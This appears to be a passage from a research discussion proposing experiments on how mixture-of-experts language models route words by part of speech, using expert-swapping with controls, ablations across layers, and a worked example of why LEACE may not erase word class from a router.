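One test could combine the swapping that Canby and colleagues recommend with words that can be two parts of speech. In "The drinks on the table", for example, "drinks" is a plural noun, so the next word should be "are" rather than "is". Researchers could record the experts that the model uses for the verb "drinks" in "She drinks", then force the model to use those experts for the noun. If the noun's usual route helps the model treat the word as a plural subject, the model should now choose "is" more often.

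Any unfamiliar route might cause such errors, so the control should use experts recorded from "drinks" as a noun in another sentence. Both swaps should replace the same number of experts, at the same layers and with similar routing weights. Both swaps then involve the same word and cause about the same amount of disruption. Agreement errors should rise more when the replacement route comes from a verb.

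The sentences that supply the two routes should also match in topic and, where possible, in the preceding word, since either can change a route by itself. Researchers should repeat the test in several kinds of text and check that neither swap harms tasks unrelated to word class, such as recalling facts, more than the other does. Agreement is a better measure than overall prediction error, which rises after almost any damage.

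If they remove experts instead of swapping them, the random experts used for comparison must be active on the same tokens, which was not the case in Ternovtsii and Bilak's test. They should also remove experts at several layers together, because OLMoE lost little when most of a token's experts were missing from one early layer. Choosing the experts on one set of sentences and testing them on another, with the criteria fixed in advance, would guard against chance findings.

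A further experiment could erase word class from the router's input but leave the experts' input unchanged. This would separate the router's use of word class from the experts' use of it. LEACE might not be enough for this, even though a router only takes weighted sums. Suppose half of the nouns have a hidden state of 2 and half of −2, while every verb is at 0. Both classes already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing. Yet if the router scores three experts as x, −x and 1 for a state x, it sends the nouns to experts 1 and 2 and all the verbs to expert 3. Researchers would therefore have to check that the routes no longer predict word class before measuring changes in behavior.
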